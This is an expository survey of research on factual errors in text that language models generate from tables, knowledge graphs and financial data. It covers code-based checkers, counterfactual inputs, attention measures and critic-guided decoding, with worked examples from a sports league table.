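A small change to R can reverse the result. "Most teams with at least eight losses won more than half their matches" is about Brook, Corby, Dale and Elm. Only Brook and Corby won more than half their matches, and two of the four teams is not a majority, so the sentence is false.

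The definitions are precise, but they don't always match how readers understand the words. "Some teams won at least three matches" counts as true even if every team did, although it suggests that some did not. "Most" can suggest a clear majority rather than 51 percent. "All unbeaten teams lost at least ten matches" also counts as true, because the league has no unbeaten teams and the empty set is a subset of every set. Whoever writes the code has to choose an interpretation, and that choice can change the verdict.

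### STAT-TO-TEXT

In September 2026, Eida and colleagues used these conditions to test language models in a task called STAT-TO-TEXT. GPT-5.5 produced 100 synthetic tables on subjects such as healthcare, farming and sport, each with 15 rows and five to ten columns. Four open models then wrote 20 statements about each table. The prompt specified a mixture of universal ("all"), existential ("at least one"), majority ("most"), negative ("no") and conditional ("if … then") statements.

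In the second step, each model wrote a Python script to check its own statements, with one function per statement. The model was given the statements and the column headings but not the cells, so it had to write general tests and could not fit them to the values. The script then ran on the full table and printed a verdict and a short explanation for each statement.

| Model | Tables completed | Within the table's content | True according to the checker | Row coverage | Column coverage | Quantifier coverage |
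|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 100% | 48.7% | 95.0% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 99.4% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 96.0% | 87.3% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 99.5% | 93.8% | 100% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

Fewer than half of Llama 3.1 8B's statements passed the check, even though none of them mentioned a column, entity, category or value from outside the table. A test for invented content would have missed every error in them. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best current ones, so these error rates are out of date.

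Coverage did not reveal the problem either. Row and column coverage are the shares of rows and columns that at least one statement refers to. They are easy to raise, since one statement about all the patients in a table would seem to cover every row even if it is false. Quantifier coverage is the share of the five kinds of statement that a model used. Llama 70B used nearly all five on every table but was right less often than GPT-OSS 20B, which relied heavily on universal statements.

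GPT-OSS 20B wrote no statements for nine tables, and another 13 tables were lost at the checking stage. Reasoning models sometimes used up their token allowance before writing any statements. If every statement about a missing table counted as a failure, GPT-OSS 20B's score would fall from 87 to 68 percent, about level with Llama 70B at 67 percent. That would be a harsh way to score the statements themselves, but it is a fair measure of how often the whole procedure produces a verified one.

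### How often the checkers were wrong

Eida and colleagues also judged the statements for 30 random tables per model by hand, 2,400 statements in all.

| Model | True according to the checker | True according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

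The checkers disagreed with people on 211 statements, rejecting 172 true ones and accepting 39 false ones. The published percentages imply that the checkers accepted about 1,790 statements and rejected 610, so about 98 percent of the accepted statements were true, but so were 28 percent of the rejected ones. The method is therefore much better for deciding which sentences to keep than for identifying which ones a model should correct.

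Agreement of 97.5 percent is also a poor measure of how reliable the rejections are. GPT-OSS 120B's checkers rejected only about 34 of its 600 statements, and people judged about 14 of those to be true.

Most of the unusual failures came from Llama 8B. One of its checkers tested the claim that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertilizer. It found a corn farm that used 611 kg, which proved the claim, but listed that farm as a violation. Another rejected the claim that most employees had a rating of at least 4.0 because one employee had 3.8. A third rejected the claim that every player was a guard, center or forward and listed all 15 players as violations. In at least eight cases, a checker reported no violations and still returned "false".

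The prompt may have contributed to some of these errors. For conditional statements, it gave Llama 8B a pattern that returns "true" only if no row breaks the rule. That pattern is right for "if" and "all", but using it for "most" or "at least one" would produce the kind of mistake seen with the employees and the corn farm.

Each model's score also depends on how well it writes code, because it wrote its own checkers. The human judgements partly correct for this, and they still show a gap of 40 percentage points between the weakest and strongest models. But the study cannot separate the effects of size, model family and training for reasoning. A model that writes both the statement and the checker may also make the same mistake in both. For example, a model that takes "most" to mean "at least half" could write a false statement and a checker that accepts it.

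Small, clean tables make the translation into code easier. If the league table ended with a total row, the Python code above would count six teams instead of five and reject a true sentence, since three is not more than half of six. A model that received only the headings could not detect the extra row. *RePanda* (2025), which also translates statements about tables into Python queries, gives its model the table as well as the statement. Access to the table makes such problems detectable, but it also allows a model to write code that matches an answer it has already predicted. Onderková found that database queries were less reliable on Wikipedia tables with irregular layouts.

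Running code also doesn't check whether a statement is worth making. In one published example, GPT-OSS 120B wrote 20 statements about a table of patients, and its checker accepted 18. Eight of the 20 are generalisations about only one or two patients, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid these. For example, "No hypertension patient is a smoker" is based on the table's only patient with hypertension. Other statements use a limit taken directly from the data, such as "No smoker has a BMI below 22.5", where 22.5 is the lowest BMI among smokers. A model can always find true statements of this kind, so a high score may partly reflect a choice of cautious or pointless statements.

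### Numerical claims in finance

Financial reports are a harder test because their figures come with units, periods and accounting definitions. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid single figures in the annual reports of 453 large US companies and asked models to restore them from the tables and nearby sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6 percent and Llama 3.3 70B restored 37.0 percent, though newer models have since replaced both. Many of Llama's errors were in scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million", and correcting these alone would have raised its accuracy to 57.7 percent.

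Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the calculation becomes more complex, but the evidence for the best models is thin. The main test had only ten figures that required several steps, so the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90 percent and Claude's 80 percent is one answer. Gemini also did better on calculations with two quantities (96.3 percent) than on simple lookups (91.8 percent).

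Small models can have the right inputs and still get the arithmetic wrong. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), calculations run in Python had no errors, but Mistral 7B reported a 9.44 percent fall, from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, as a 6.83 percent rise. The newer Ministral 3 8B solved 72 percent of the problems, but whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recomputes calculated figures in finished answers. The system selects the formula that a claim implies from a library of 47, takes the inputs from table cells and accepts the claimed figure if it is within 0.5 percent of the result. Claims that required a calculation had the highest error rate of the six kinds examined, 28.4 percent. Words like "approximately" and "roughly" caused about half of the system's false alarms, because they don't specify how far a figure may be from the exact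 value.

More capable systems seem to fail mainly by choosing the wrong inputs. *FinVerify* (2026) sorted 190 wrong answers from financial agents, which are language models that search for data and use tools. Only two were errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. A program that uses revenue from the wrong quarter still runs, and rerunning it gives the same wrong answer. For text about a table, an evaluator therefore has to check both that the code runs and that it selects the right rows and columns.

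Comparing two translations of the same text is one way to catch bad ones. In *FormaFin* (2026), a small model converts financial clauses into formulas, and another model's answer is accepted only if it matches the formula's result. At least 99 percent of the accepted answers were correct, even when the answering model got only 24.1 percent of all questions right. The check wrongly flagged about 5 percent of correct answers, but at most 0.8 percent on clauses where two formula-writing models provably agreed. Each question had one right answer, so the method may work less well on free text. Still, independent translations would address a weakness of STAT-TO-TEXT.

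### From single claims to whole reports

A low error rate per claim can still leave many documents with errors. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four recent systems write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, using only official filings and related company documents. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the same documents, recalculating figures where necessary. The documents contradicted only 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the claims, depending on the system, but 37 to 41 percent of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

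If each of n claims had the same independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a memo would be

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, made about 63 claims per memo and had an error rate of 1.77 percent. If errors were independent, about 68 percent of its memos would contain at least one, but only 37 percent did because the errors were concentrated in fewer memos. A faulty Codex memo had three contradicted claims on average, compared with about 1.5 for the other systems. A third of Codex's contradicted claims wrongly stated that a figure was not disclosed. In a memo on Home Depot, for example, three sections made this mistake about comparable sales growth, which the company's earnings release gives as 0.8 percent.

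People checked a sample of the contradictions and confirmed 94 percent of them. Luo and colleagues left the results of their audit of verified claims blank, so it is unclear how many errors the checker missed. They also did not count unresolved claims as errors. The true share of faulty memos could therefore be higher.

### Contradictions between sentences

A report can also contradict itself. *TVIR* (2026), a study of generated research reports, defines a contradiction as two or more statements that cannot all be true and that the report does not reconcile. For example, "Arden won 16 of its 20 matches" contradicts "Arden's five defeats all came away from home", because 16 wins and five defeats would require at least 21 matches. A reader can spot this conflict without the table, but needs the table to know which sentence to correct.

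Sentences that are all true of the same table cannot contradict each other, as long as their words keep the same meaning throughout. Checking every sentence against the data therefore also rules out contradictions. A consistent report can still be wrong, for example if it gives Arden 15 wins throughout and the table shows a different number. Searching for contradictions is most useful when the data are unavailable or when a claim is hard to turn into code.

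Language models have been unreliable at this search. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested them on documents in which one sentence conflicts with the rest, for example by giving a different number. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, classified about three quarters of the documents correctly. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, GPT-4o scored highest of the models tested, with an F1 of only 48 percent. On errors that required reasoning, such as a claim about passenger growth that contradicts a table, it scored 38 percent.

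Models can also flag correct data as faulty. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) asked models whether a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement agreed with one another. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95 to 100 percent of the correct sets as faulty. Panda attributes such results partly to missing information and to assumptions that the prompt encouraged. For instance, under one rule in the benchmark, retained earnings should change by the amount of net income, but in real accounts dividends also reduce them. A model that applies the rule without knowing the dividends can report a nonexistent error.

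The best-calibrated model raised no false alarms. It found every inserted error when the figures were exact, but only 79 percent when they were rounded as in a real report. Rounding is a problem for programs too. A test for exact equality would reject three shares of 33.3 percent that should add up to 100, while a tolerance wide enough to accept them would also accept a real error of 0.1 percentage points.

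## Experiments on causes: altered inputs and model internals

Running code on the league table shows that "Arden lost five matches" is false, but not why the model wrote "five". The model may have misread the table, for example by taking a number from the wrong cell, or it may have relied on something it learned in training instead. If Arden were a real club with a famous five-defeat season, the model might write "five" because that number usually followed the club's name in its training data. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer table layout could reduce misreading but would do little against a strong association learned in training.

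Researchers can rarely tell from a single wrong sentence which of these happened. They have therefore changed the facts in the input to see whether the errors change, compared tables from before and after a model's training, and measured activity inside models as the models answer questions.

### Real, swapped and invented facts

Suppose a system has to put one triple about a birth year into words. Sedoc and colleagues illustrate three versions of the task.

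| Version | Triple | What the model could have learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | (Barack Obama, birth year, 1961) | The same year |
| Counterfactual | (Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961) | A different year, 1986 |
| Fictional | (Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397) | Nothing about this person |

If a model takes Obama's birth year from memorized training data instead of the factual triple, its output is still correct, so ordinary test data can hide the problem. With the counterfactual triple, the same model produces a year that contradicts the input. The fictional triple has no memorized answer, so a wrong year suggests a problem with reading or copying. A model with only a reading problem should make about as many errors on all three versions, while a model that overrides its input with memorized facts should make the most errors on the counterfactual one.

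Altered inputs also take away helpful knowledge, so the separation is not perfect. Jobanputra and Demberg (2024), in *TeamSaarLST at the GEM'24 Data-to-text Task*, show a counterfactual input in which *What Ever Happened to Baby Jane?* has Horst Köhler as its author, *I Am a Cat* as its sequel and 1 January 1726 as its release date. Their system reproduced these facts faithfully but clumsily, and they suspect this was because it could not determine whether the title belonged to a film or a book. Similarly, a model can use what it learned in training to choose a pronoun for Obama, but not for an unfamiliar name such as Wonyer Lator. Lower scores on altered inputs can therefore reflect missing background knowledge as well as conflict between the input and what the model has learned.

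The method comes from *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2023). They had GPT-3.5, now obsolete, describe all three versions of 70 Wikidata graphs about people. Each graph had seven triples, for a total of 490 per version.

| Version | Triples contradicted | Triples omitted | Texts with added information |
|---|---|---|---|
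| Factual | 17 | 2 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 12 | 8 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 9 | 13 | 9 of 70 |

Contradictions were most common on the factual graphs, whereas they would have been most common on the counterfactual ones if GPT-3.5 had simply overridden the input with what it learned in training. The total number of contradicted or omitted triples hardly differed between conditions (19, 20 and 22), but the model tended to misstate facts about real people and leave out facts about invented ones. The counts are small, and the researchers labelled the triples themselves after crowdworkers agreed hardly better than chance.

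The additions point to another influence of training. In all three versions, GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that a person "was survived by" a spouse, child or parent, without any basis in the triples. It cannot have learned this about an invented person, but it could have learned that biographies often contain the phrase. Fictional inputs therefore prevent the model from recalling facts about the subject, but it can still repeat common wording from its training data.

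### GEM 2024

The following year, Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to several systems in a competition, *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*. The inputs had two to seven triples each and came from either the WebNLG test set of DBpedia triples, which had been public for more than three years, or a new collection of Wikidata triples about people, with 74 properties that do not occur in WebNLG.

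Each source came in three versions. For the counterfactual version, the organisers replaced every entity with another of the same class, such as a person with another person. In one example, the Roman poet Martial replaced Nie Haisheng, a fighter pilot born in 1964. For the fictional version, they used names generated by a language model.

The table breaks down the human ratings that Sedoc and colleagues collected for the six English systems that covered both sources. Raters used a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better, and were told to ignore whether the facts were true. Each figure is an average over 360 texts. "Fine-tuned" means the team trained the model further for the task.

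| System | Omissions: factual | Omissions: counterfactual | Omissions: fictional | Additions: factual | Additions: counterfactual | Additions: fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST (prompted Mixtral) | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.95 | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo (Mistral, in several steps) | 5.63 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN (fine-tuned Mistral) | 5.48 | 5.33 | 5.48 | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
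| OSU CompLing (fine-tuned Llama 2) | 4.99 | 4.74 | 4.47 | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small (rules, then T5) | 4.66 | 4.36 | 4.38 | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 5.60 | 5.57 | 5.54 | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |

The five systems that use a language model did somewhat worse on altered inputs. On counterfactual inputs, their average score fell by 0.20 points for omissions and 0.45 for additions. On fictional inputs, it fell by 0.18 and 0.35. Sedoc and colleagues call the overall drop "rather moderate", which seems fair, since the best and worst systems differed by 1.25 points for additions on factual inputs. But some texts may still have had serious errors, because an average drop of 0.45 could mean that almost half the texts lost one point or that 7.5 percent of them fell from 7 to 1.

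RDFpyrealb is a useful control because its handwritten rules contain no learned facts about real people such as Obama or Lady Gaga. None of its scores in the table fell by more than 0.08 points. DCU-NLG-Small also starts with handwritten rules, but then T5, a small language model, rewrites the text to make it more fluent. Its score for additions fell by 0.57 points on counterfactual inputs. The two systems use different rules, which could also affect the scores, but the comparison suggests that the language model caused most of the drop. On the Wikidata inputs alone, however, even RDFpyrealb's score for additions fell by 0.18 points on the counterfactual version and 0.24 on the fictional one, so differences of that size can evidently arise without any learned knowledge.

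It is less clear that conflict with learned facts was the reason. If it were, scores should be lower on counterfactual inputs than on fictional ones. For additions, three of the five systems fit this pattern, but DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing did worse on fictional inputs. A seventh system, which used GPT-4 and covered only the DBpedia inputs, fits the prediction well, with scores of 5.82 on factual, 5.29 on counterfactual and 5.73 on fictional inputs. The three systems that wrote in Spanish also fit it well, as all scored lowest for additions on counterfactual inputs. However, two of them translated their English texts, so they add little independent evidence.

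The ratings also can't show whether a system wrote down a remembered fact. A text that gives Lady Gaga's real birth year would lose points for additions, but so would one that correctly calls her American when the input doesn't mention her nationality. The five systems' grammar scores also fell by 0.36 points on counterfactual inputs and 0.35 on fictional ones, about as much as their scores for additions. Remembering a birth year doesn't make a sentence ungrammatical, so either strange inputs make models write worse in general, or strange texts make people rate everything lower. In the same study, the LLM judges' scores for additions fell by only 0.15 points on counterfactual inputs and 0.02 on fictional ones.

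A check by Jobanputra and Demberg, who built SaarLST, also suggests that Mixtral rarely replaced the input data with memorized facts. A student assistant examined 40 of Mixtral's texts on counterfactual and fictional inputs with more than three properties, and found only one text with an omission and one with an addition. The check is not conclusive, since it covered only 40 texts and used one annotator.

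The GEM results support a modest effect of unfamiliar or conflicting facts, but they don't show how much of it comes from conflict. Sedoc and colleagues tested whether systems differed from one another. They did not report testing whether each system's scores differed between versions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Tables from after the training cutoff

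Test data that appeared in a model's training data can also inflate the model's results, which is why Kasner and Dušek collected new inputs. GEM 2024 showed little sign of this effect. On factual inputs, SaarLST and DipInfo-UniTo had higher scores for additions on the new Wikidata triples than on the public WebNLG ones. But Wikipedia probably contains many of the same Wikidata facts, so the models may already have learned them in training.

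In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by collecting tables that did not exist when the models were trained. Their program searches Wikipedia for pages about recent events, such as elections and sports competitions, and for pages created after a chosen date. They used tables from February to May 2025 and compared them with LoTNLG, a benchmark of LogicNLG tables that were available when the models were trained.

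Subject matter could also affect the comparison, because 73 of the 100 tables in the old benchmark are about sport. The researchers therefore made two new sets, one of 100 tables with the same mix of subjects as LoTNLG and one of 200 tables divided equally among sport, politics, culture and other subjects. Six open models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, wrote statements about the tables. The prompt specified the type of inference, such as a count or a comparison, in one setting, while the model could choose it in the other.

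Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,000 statements from each set, 250 from each of four models. For prompts that specified the inference, the table also shows the share of statements that TAPEX, the table-checking model, classified as supported.

| Measure | Old tables | New tables, same subjects | New tables, balanced subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported according to TAPEX, average of six models | 82% | 81% | 77% |
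| Incorrect facts marked by people, per 1,000 statements | 300 | 226 | 269 |
| All errors marked by people, per 1,000 statements | 539 | 444 | 480 |

Four of the six models had significantly lower TAPEX scores on the balanced new tables than on the old ones. Most of this drop occurred because the new set had fewer sports tables, rather than because the models had not seen the data. When the old and new sets had the same mix of subjects, the drop almost disappeared and was not statistically significant for any model.

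People found fewer errors on the new tables, whichever set they checked, partly because the models made safer statements about them. For example, a model might write that France is in qualifying group D, which only repeats a cell, whereas on an old table it might write that three episodes had ratings above 16 percent, which requires counting. Onderková and colleagues suggest that the models followed familiar patterns on the old tables. If so, familiarity led the models to make more ambitious statements and more mistakes.

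The automatic scores may depend on how familiar the data is to the checker. TAPAS, the other table-checking model, gave five of the six models scores three to 12 points lower on the new tables about the same subjects, although people found fewer errors there. Both checkers were trained on older Wikipedia tables, and Onderková notes that LoTNLG comes from TabFact, an earlier fact-checking dataset. Lower scores on new tables could therefore mean that the checker, rather than the model generating the text, is less reliable on them. A developer who relied only on TAPAS would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the models had memorised the old benchmark.

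If memorisation helped, the models should have made fewer errors on the old test data than on the new, but for these models and tables they did not. This does not prove that memorisation has no effect, because the two sets contain different tables and the statements about them differ in difficulty. A model could have benefited from remembering old tables while also attempting harder statements about them.

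Many of the errors on new tables were misreadings. One table listed only the awards that the film *Bird* had won at a festival, and a model concluded that *Bird* had won the most awards of any film there. Another model wrote that Myanmar had the second-highest number of people missing after an earthquake, "equal to the total across all countries affected". It had apparently treated the total row as another country. The models also confused rows with columns and misunderstood headings. They could not have memorised these tables, so at least some errors occur without a conflict between the table and facts the model has learned.

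Paired tables would separate the two causes better. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes a test that changes the values in relational tables so that they conflict with what models have learned, then compares the answers with those for the original tables. The questions include lookups, comparisons, totals and combinations of several tables. Each question stays the same while the facts change, so a difference in accuracy can't come from one set of tables covering easier subjects.

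### Measuring attention and grounding

Altering a model's input shows how its output changes, but not what happens inside it. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of misreading and overriding in the activity of two components of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates it in every layer. In each layer, attention heads compute attention weights, which set how much information a token takes from each earlier token. For each token, a head's weights add up to 1. A feed-forward network then transforms the token's vector. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks store much of what a model learned in training.

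The main experiment used 5,000 questions about films, each paired with up to 20 triples from a knowledge graph. The answer to each question was one step away in the graph from an entity named in the question. For example, a triple stating that the film *Conspiracy* came out in 2001 answers a question about its release year. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered the questions, and the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not sufficiently match the correct one.

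Their first measure is structural shortcut reliance (SSR). It separates the triples on the shortest path between the question and the correct answer, which they call core cues, from the rest of the input. For each answer token, attention head and layer, they subtract the attention on the rest from the attention on the core cues, then average the results:

SSR = average of (attention on core cues − attention on the rest)

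If the question is how many matches Elm lost, the core cue in the league table is (Elm, losses, 17). If the model puts 80 percent of its attention on that triple and 20 percent on the rest, SSR is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The median in the film experiment was 0.727, which corresponds to about 86 percent of attention on the core cues.

The second measure, the semantic alignment score (SAS), compares the model's vector for each answer token with vectors for the relevant triples in the input:

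SAS = (1/T) × Σₜ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)

Here T is the number of answer tokens, hₜ is the vector for token t in the second-to-last layer, and gᵢ is the vector for triple i. A low SAS means the model's representation of its answer does not closely resemble any of the relevant facts in the input.

On average, hallucinated answers had a higher SSR and a lower SAS. Li and colleagues conclude that attention concentrates on shortcut-like cues while the feed-forward layers fail to ground the answer in the supplied facts, so the model relies on what it learned in training instead. The differences are statistically significant but small. Correlations with hallucination were only 0.05 in absolute value for SSR and 0.15 for SAS, so in a linear fit SSR would account for about 0.25 percent of the variation and SAS for about 2 percent.

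The two measures are more informative together. The table groups the answers by whether each measure was high or low and gives the share of hallucinated answers in each group. The second column of results is for questions that require two steps through the graph, and the third is for 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables.

| SSR | SAS | Graph, one step | Graph, two steps | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
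| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

Broad attention with good alignment had the lowest hallucination rate in every column. Otherwise, the role of attention was inconsistent. When alignment was low, concentrated attention went with fewer hallucinations on one-step questions but many more on two-step questions. This makes sense if the core cue in a one-step question is the only fact the model needs. For example, a reader who wants to know how many matches Elm lost can look at Elm's losses and ignore the other teams. Calling concentrated attention a "shortcut" is more convincing when a question requires several facts.

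On tables, the model hallucinated in more than 80 percent of cases in every group. The measures differ significantly between right and wrong answers there too, but they would hardly help a user decide which answers to trust.

### Detecting hallucinations from the signals

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict hallucinations from SSR and SAS. They evaluated it with AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen hallucinated answer than to a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

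| Signals used | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SSR only | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SAS only | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Best method that does not use these signals | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Combining the signals improves detection considerably, which fits the finding that the meaning of one depends on the other. But an AUC of 0.83 still leaves many errors. For Llama 2, 56 percent of the answers the classifier flagged were hallucinated, and the classifier found 52 percent of all hallucinations. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 40 and 55 percent.

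These results cover only one-step film questions. The researchers did not report the classifier's accuracy on tables, where the measures separated right answers from wrong ones much less clearly. A more basic problem is that they use the correct answer to identify the core cues, then build the set of relevant triples for SAS around those cues. A developer who needs a detector wouldn't know the correct answer and would have to find the relevant triples another way, which could lower the accuracy.

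It would be even harder to apply to reports. A question about Elm's losses has one answer and an obvious core cue, but "Arden leads the league" depends on every row, and a season summary could reasonably start with any of several facts. The experiments therefore tested reasoning over structured input more than data-to-text generation. They also can't explain the omissions that matter in reports, where the model has to choose which facts to mention.

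### Changing a model's internal activity

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. A signal that accompanies errors may not cause them, because a third factor may produce both. For example, an ambiguous film title could scatter the model's attention and also lead to a wrong answer. In that case, forcing the attention back to the right triple would not resolve the ambiguity.

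A low SAS may be a result of the error rather than its cause. If a model answers with a year that is not in the input, its vector for that year will probably differ from the vectors for the supplied triples, whatever made it choose the year. A low SAS also doesn't show that the wrong year came from memory. Nor does it show that the feed-forward layers caused the error, because the vectors in the second-to-last layer combine the results of attention and feed-forward processing.

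An intervention provides stronger evidence than observation alone because the researcher changes one part of the model and checks whether the output changes. A common technique is activation patching, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as using two runs of the same model. Suppose the league table gives Elm 17 losses in the first run and 9 in the second. The researcher saves the activity of one component during the first run and inserts it at the same point in the second. If the answer changes from 9 to 17, that component helps carry the number from the table to the text. If nothing changes, the component's activity may have accompanied the answer without affecting it, or another component may have compensated.

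Even this result would apply only to the inputs and component tested. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to models that read computer code, repeats earlier researchers' warning that patching shows a causal contribution in a particular setup but does not fully explain how a model works.

Experiments that intervened on models given images instead of tables have shown that some attention heads affect how models resolve conflicts between input and learned knowledge. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. In one model, LLaVA-NeXT, strengthening the heads that favored learned knowledge and weakening those that favored the picture raised the share of answers that matched learned knowledge to 74 percent. The opposite change reduced it to 16 percent. As a control, the researchers also altered 100 randomly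 chosen heads. An equivalent experiment with counterfactual tables could test directly whether similar heads make a model write Lady Gaga's real birth year instead of the one in the table.

No single component is likely to control every such conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) patched attention layers in four small models that had learned contradictory facts. Patching the most effective layer in each model changed the answer in 21 to 67 percent of artificial conflicts, but in only 14 to 43 percent of real ones. The models had learned both of the conflicting facts, so the rates could differ when one fact comes from an input table.

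## Experiments with decoding

A wrong number enters the text only when the decoding procedure picks it, whatever made the model favor it. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce hallucination by changing that procedure, often without changing the model. Most of their experiments used models that are very small by present standards, such as BART-large (406 million parameters) and T5-large (770 million), so the reported error rates don't represent current models. The methods can still be used with any model whose next-word probabilities are available.

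### Greedy search, beam search and sampling

Suppose a model is summarising the league table and has written "Arden lost". The correct number is four, and the model gives the next word these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| five | 0.40 |
| four | 0.35 |
| only | 0.15 |
| just | 0.10 |

Greedy search always takes the most probable word, so it writes "five", even though true statements may be more probable overall. If "only" and "just" would both lead to "four", true sentences have 60 percent of the probability, but it is split among three wordings, each less probable than the false one.

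Beam search keeps several partial texts and compares their total probabilities. With a beam of two, it might keep "Arden lost five", with a probability of 0.40, and "Arden lost four", with 0.35, where four is the correct number. If the next word, "matches", has a probability of 0.5 after "five" and 0.8 after "four", the totals become 0.20 and 0.28, and the true sentence moves ahead. But if "matches" had a probability of 0.9 after "five", the false sentence would stay ahead with 0.36. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that beam search can entrench an error in this way when the most probable sequence is wrong.

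Sampling picks words at random according to their probabilities, so it writes "five" in 40 percent of runs. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for word i, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "five" from 40 to 51 percent, because a lower temperature shifts probability toward the tokens that were already most likely. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats low temperature as a way to make outputs more repeatable, not as a remedy for hallucination. High temperatures, however, add random errors. When Llama 3.1 8B described molecules in *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), its descriptions became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

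*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes top-p sampling, which chooses only from the most probable words whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, often 0.9. In the example, it would exclude "just" and keep "five". None of these procedures checks the words against the table, so none can detect that "five" is wrong.

### A critic that scores each word

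Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, add a classifier that does look at the data. At each step, this critic estimates the probability that the text so far, including a proposed next word w, matches the input. The procedure then picks the word with the highest combined score:

score(w) = ln P(w | data, text so far) + λ × ln P(match | data, text so far, w)

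The weight λ sets the critic's influence. Suppose the critic gives "Arden lost five" a 0.10 probability of matching the table and "Arden lost four" a 0.90 probability. With λ = 0.25, the value used for WebNLG, the critic reverses the choice:

| Next word | Model's probability | Critic's probability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| five | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.92 − 0.58 = −1.49 |
| four | 0.35 | 0.90 | −1.05 − 0.03 = −1.08 |

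At this weight, the critic can only change close decisions. It rates "four" as nine times as likely to match as "five", but that multiplies the odds in favor of "four" by only 9^0.25, or about 1.7. If the model had assigned "five" twice the probability of "four", it would still have written "five".

To save time, the critic checks only the five most probable words, so it cannot promote a correct word that the model ranks sixth or lower. Checking 15 words made little difference. Lango and Dušek also increase λ gradually over the first five tokens because the critic is unreliable when it is given only a word or two.

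The critic needs examples of both matching and non-matching text. Every opening stretch of a human-written text is a matching example. For the non-matching examples, Lango and Dušek compared five ways of creating errors automatically, such as replacing the last word with a random one. The generator was a small BART model trained on WebNLG. Five specialists then annotated 600 outputs, six for each of 100 WebNLG inputs, without knowing which method produced each one. A major hallucination is a fact that the data do not support, and a lower average rank is better.

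| Source of the critic's negative examples | Texts with a major hallucination | Texts with an omission | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40% | 25% | 3.61 |
| Random words | 30% | 20% | 3.38 |
| Random words and sentences | 29% | 27% | 3.43 |
| Likely words from a model without the data | 29% | 23% | 3.54 |
| Likely words from the generator | 37% | 26% | 3.53 |
| Whole texts from the generator | 37% | 26% | 3.54 |

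The simplest critic, trained with random words, reduced hallucinations and omissions. Its advantage grew with input size, and major hallucinations fell by 20 percentage points for inputs with at least five triples. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since a drop from 40 to 30 percent is a difference of ten texts, and the researchers did not report a significance test for the annotations. One annotator repeated 60 of another's judgements, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was good for major hallucinations (0.68) and better for omissions (0.88).

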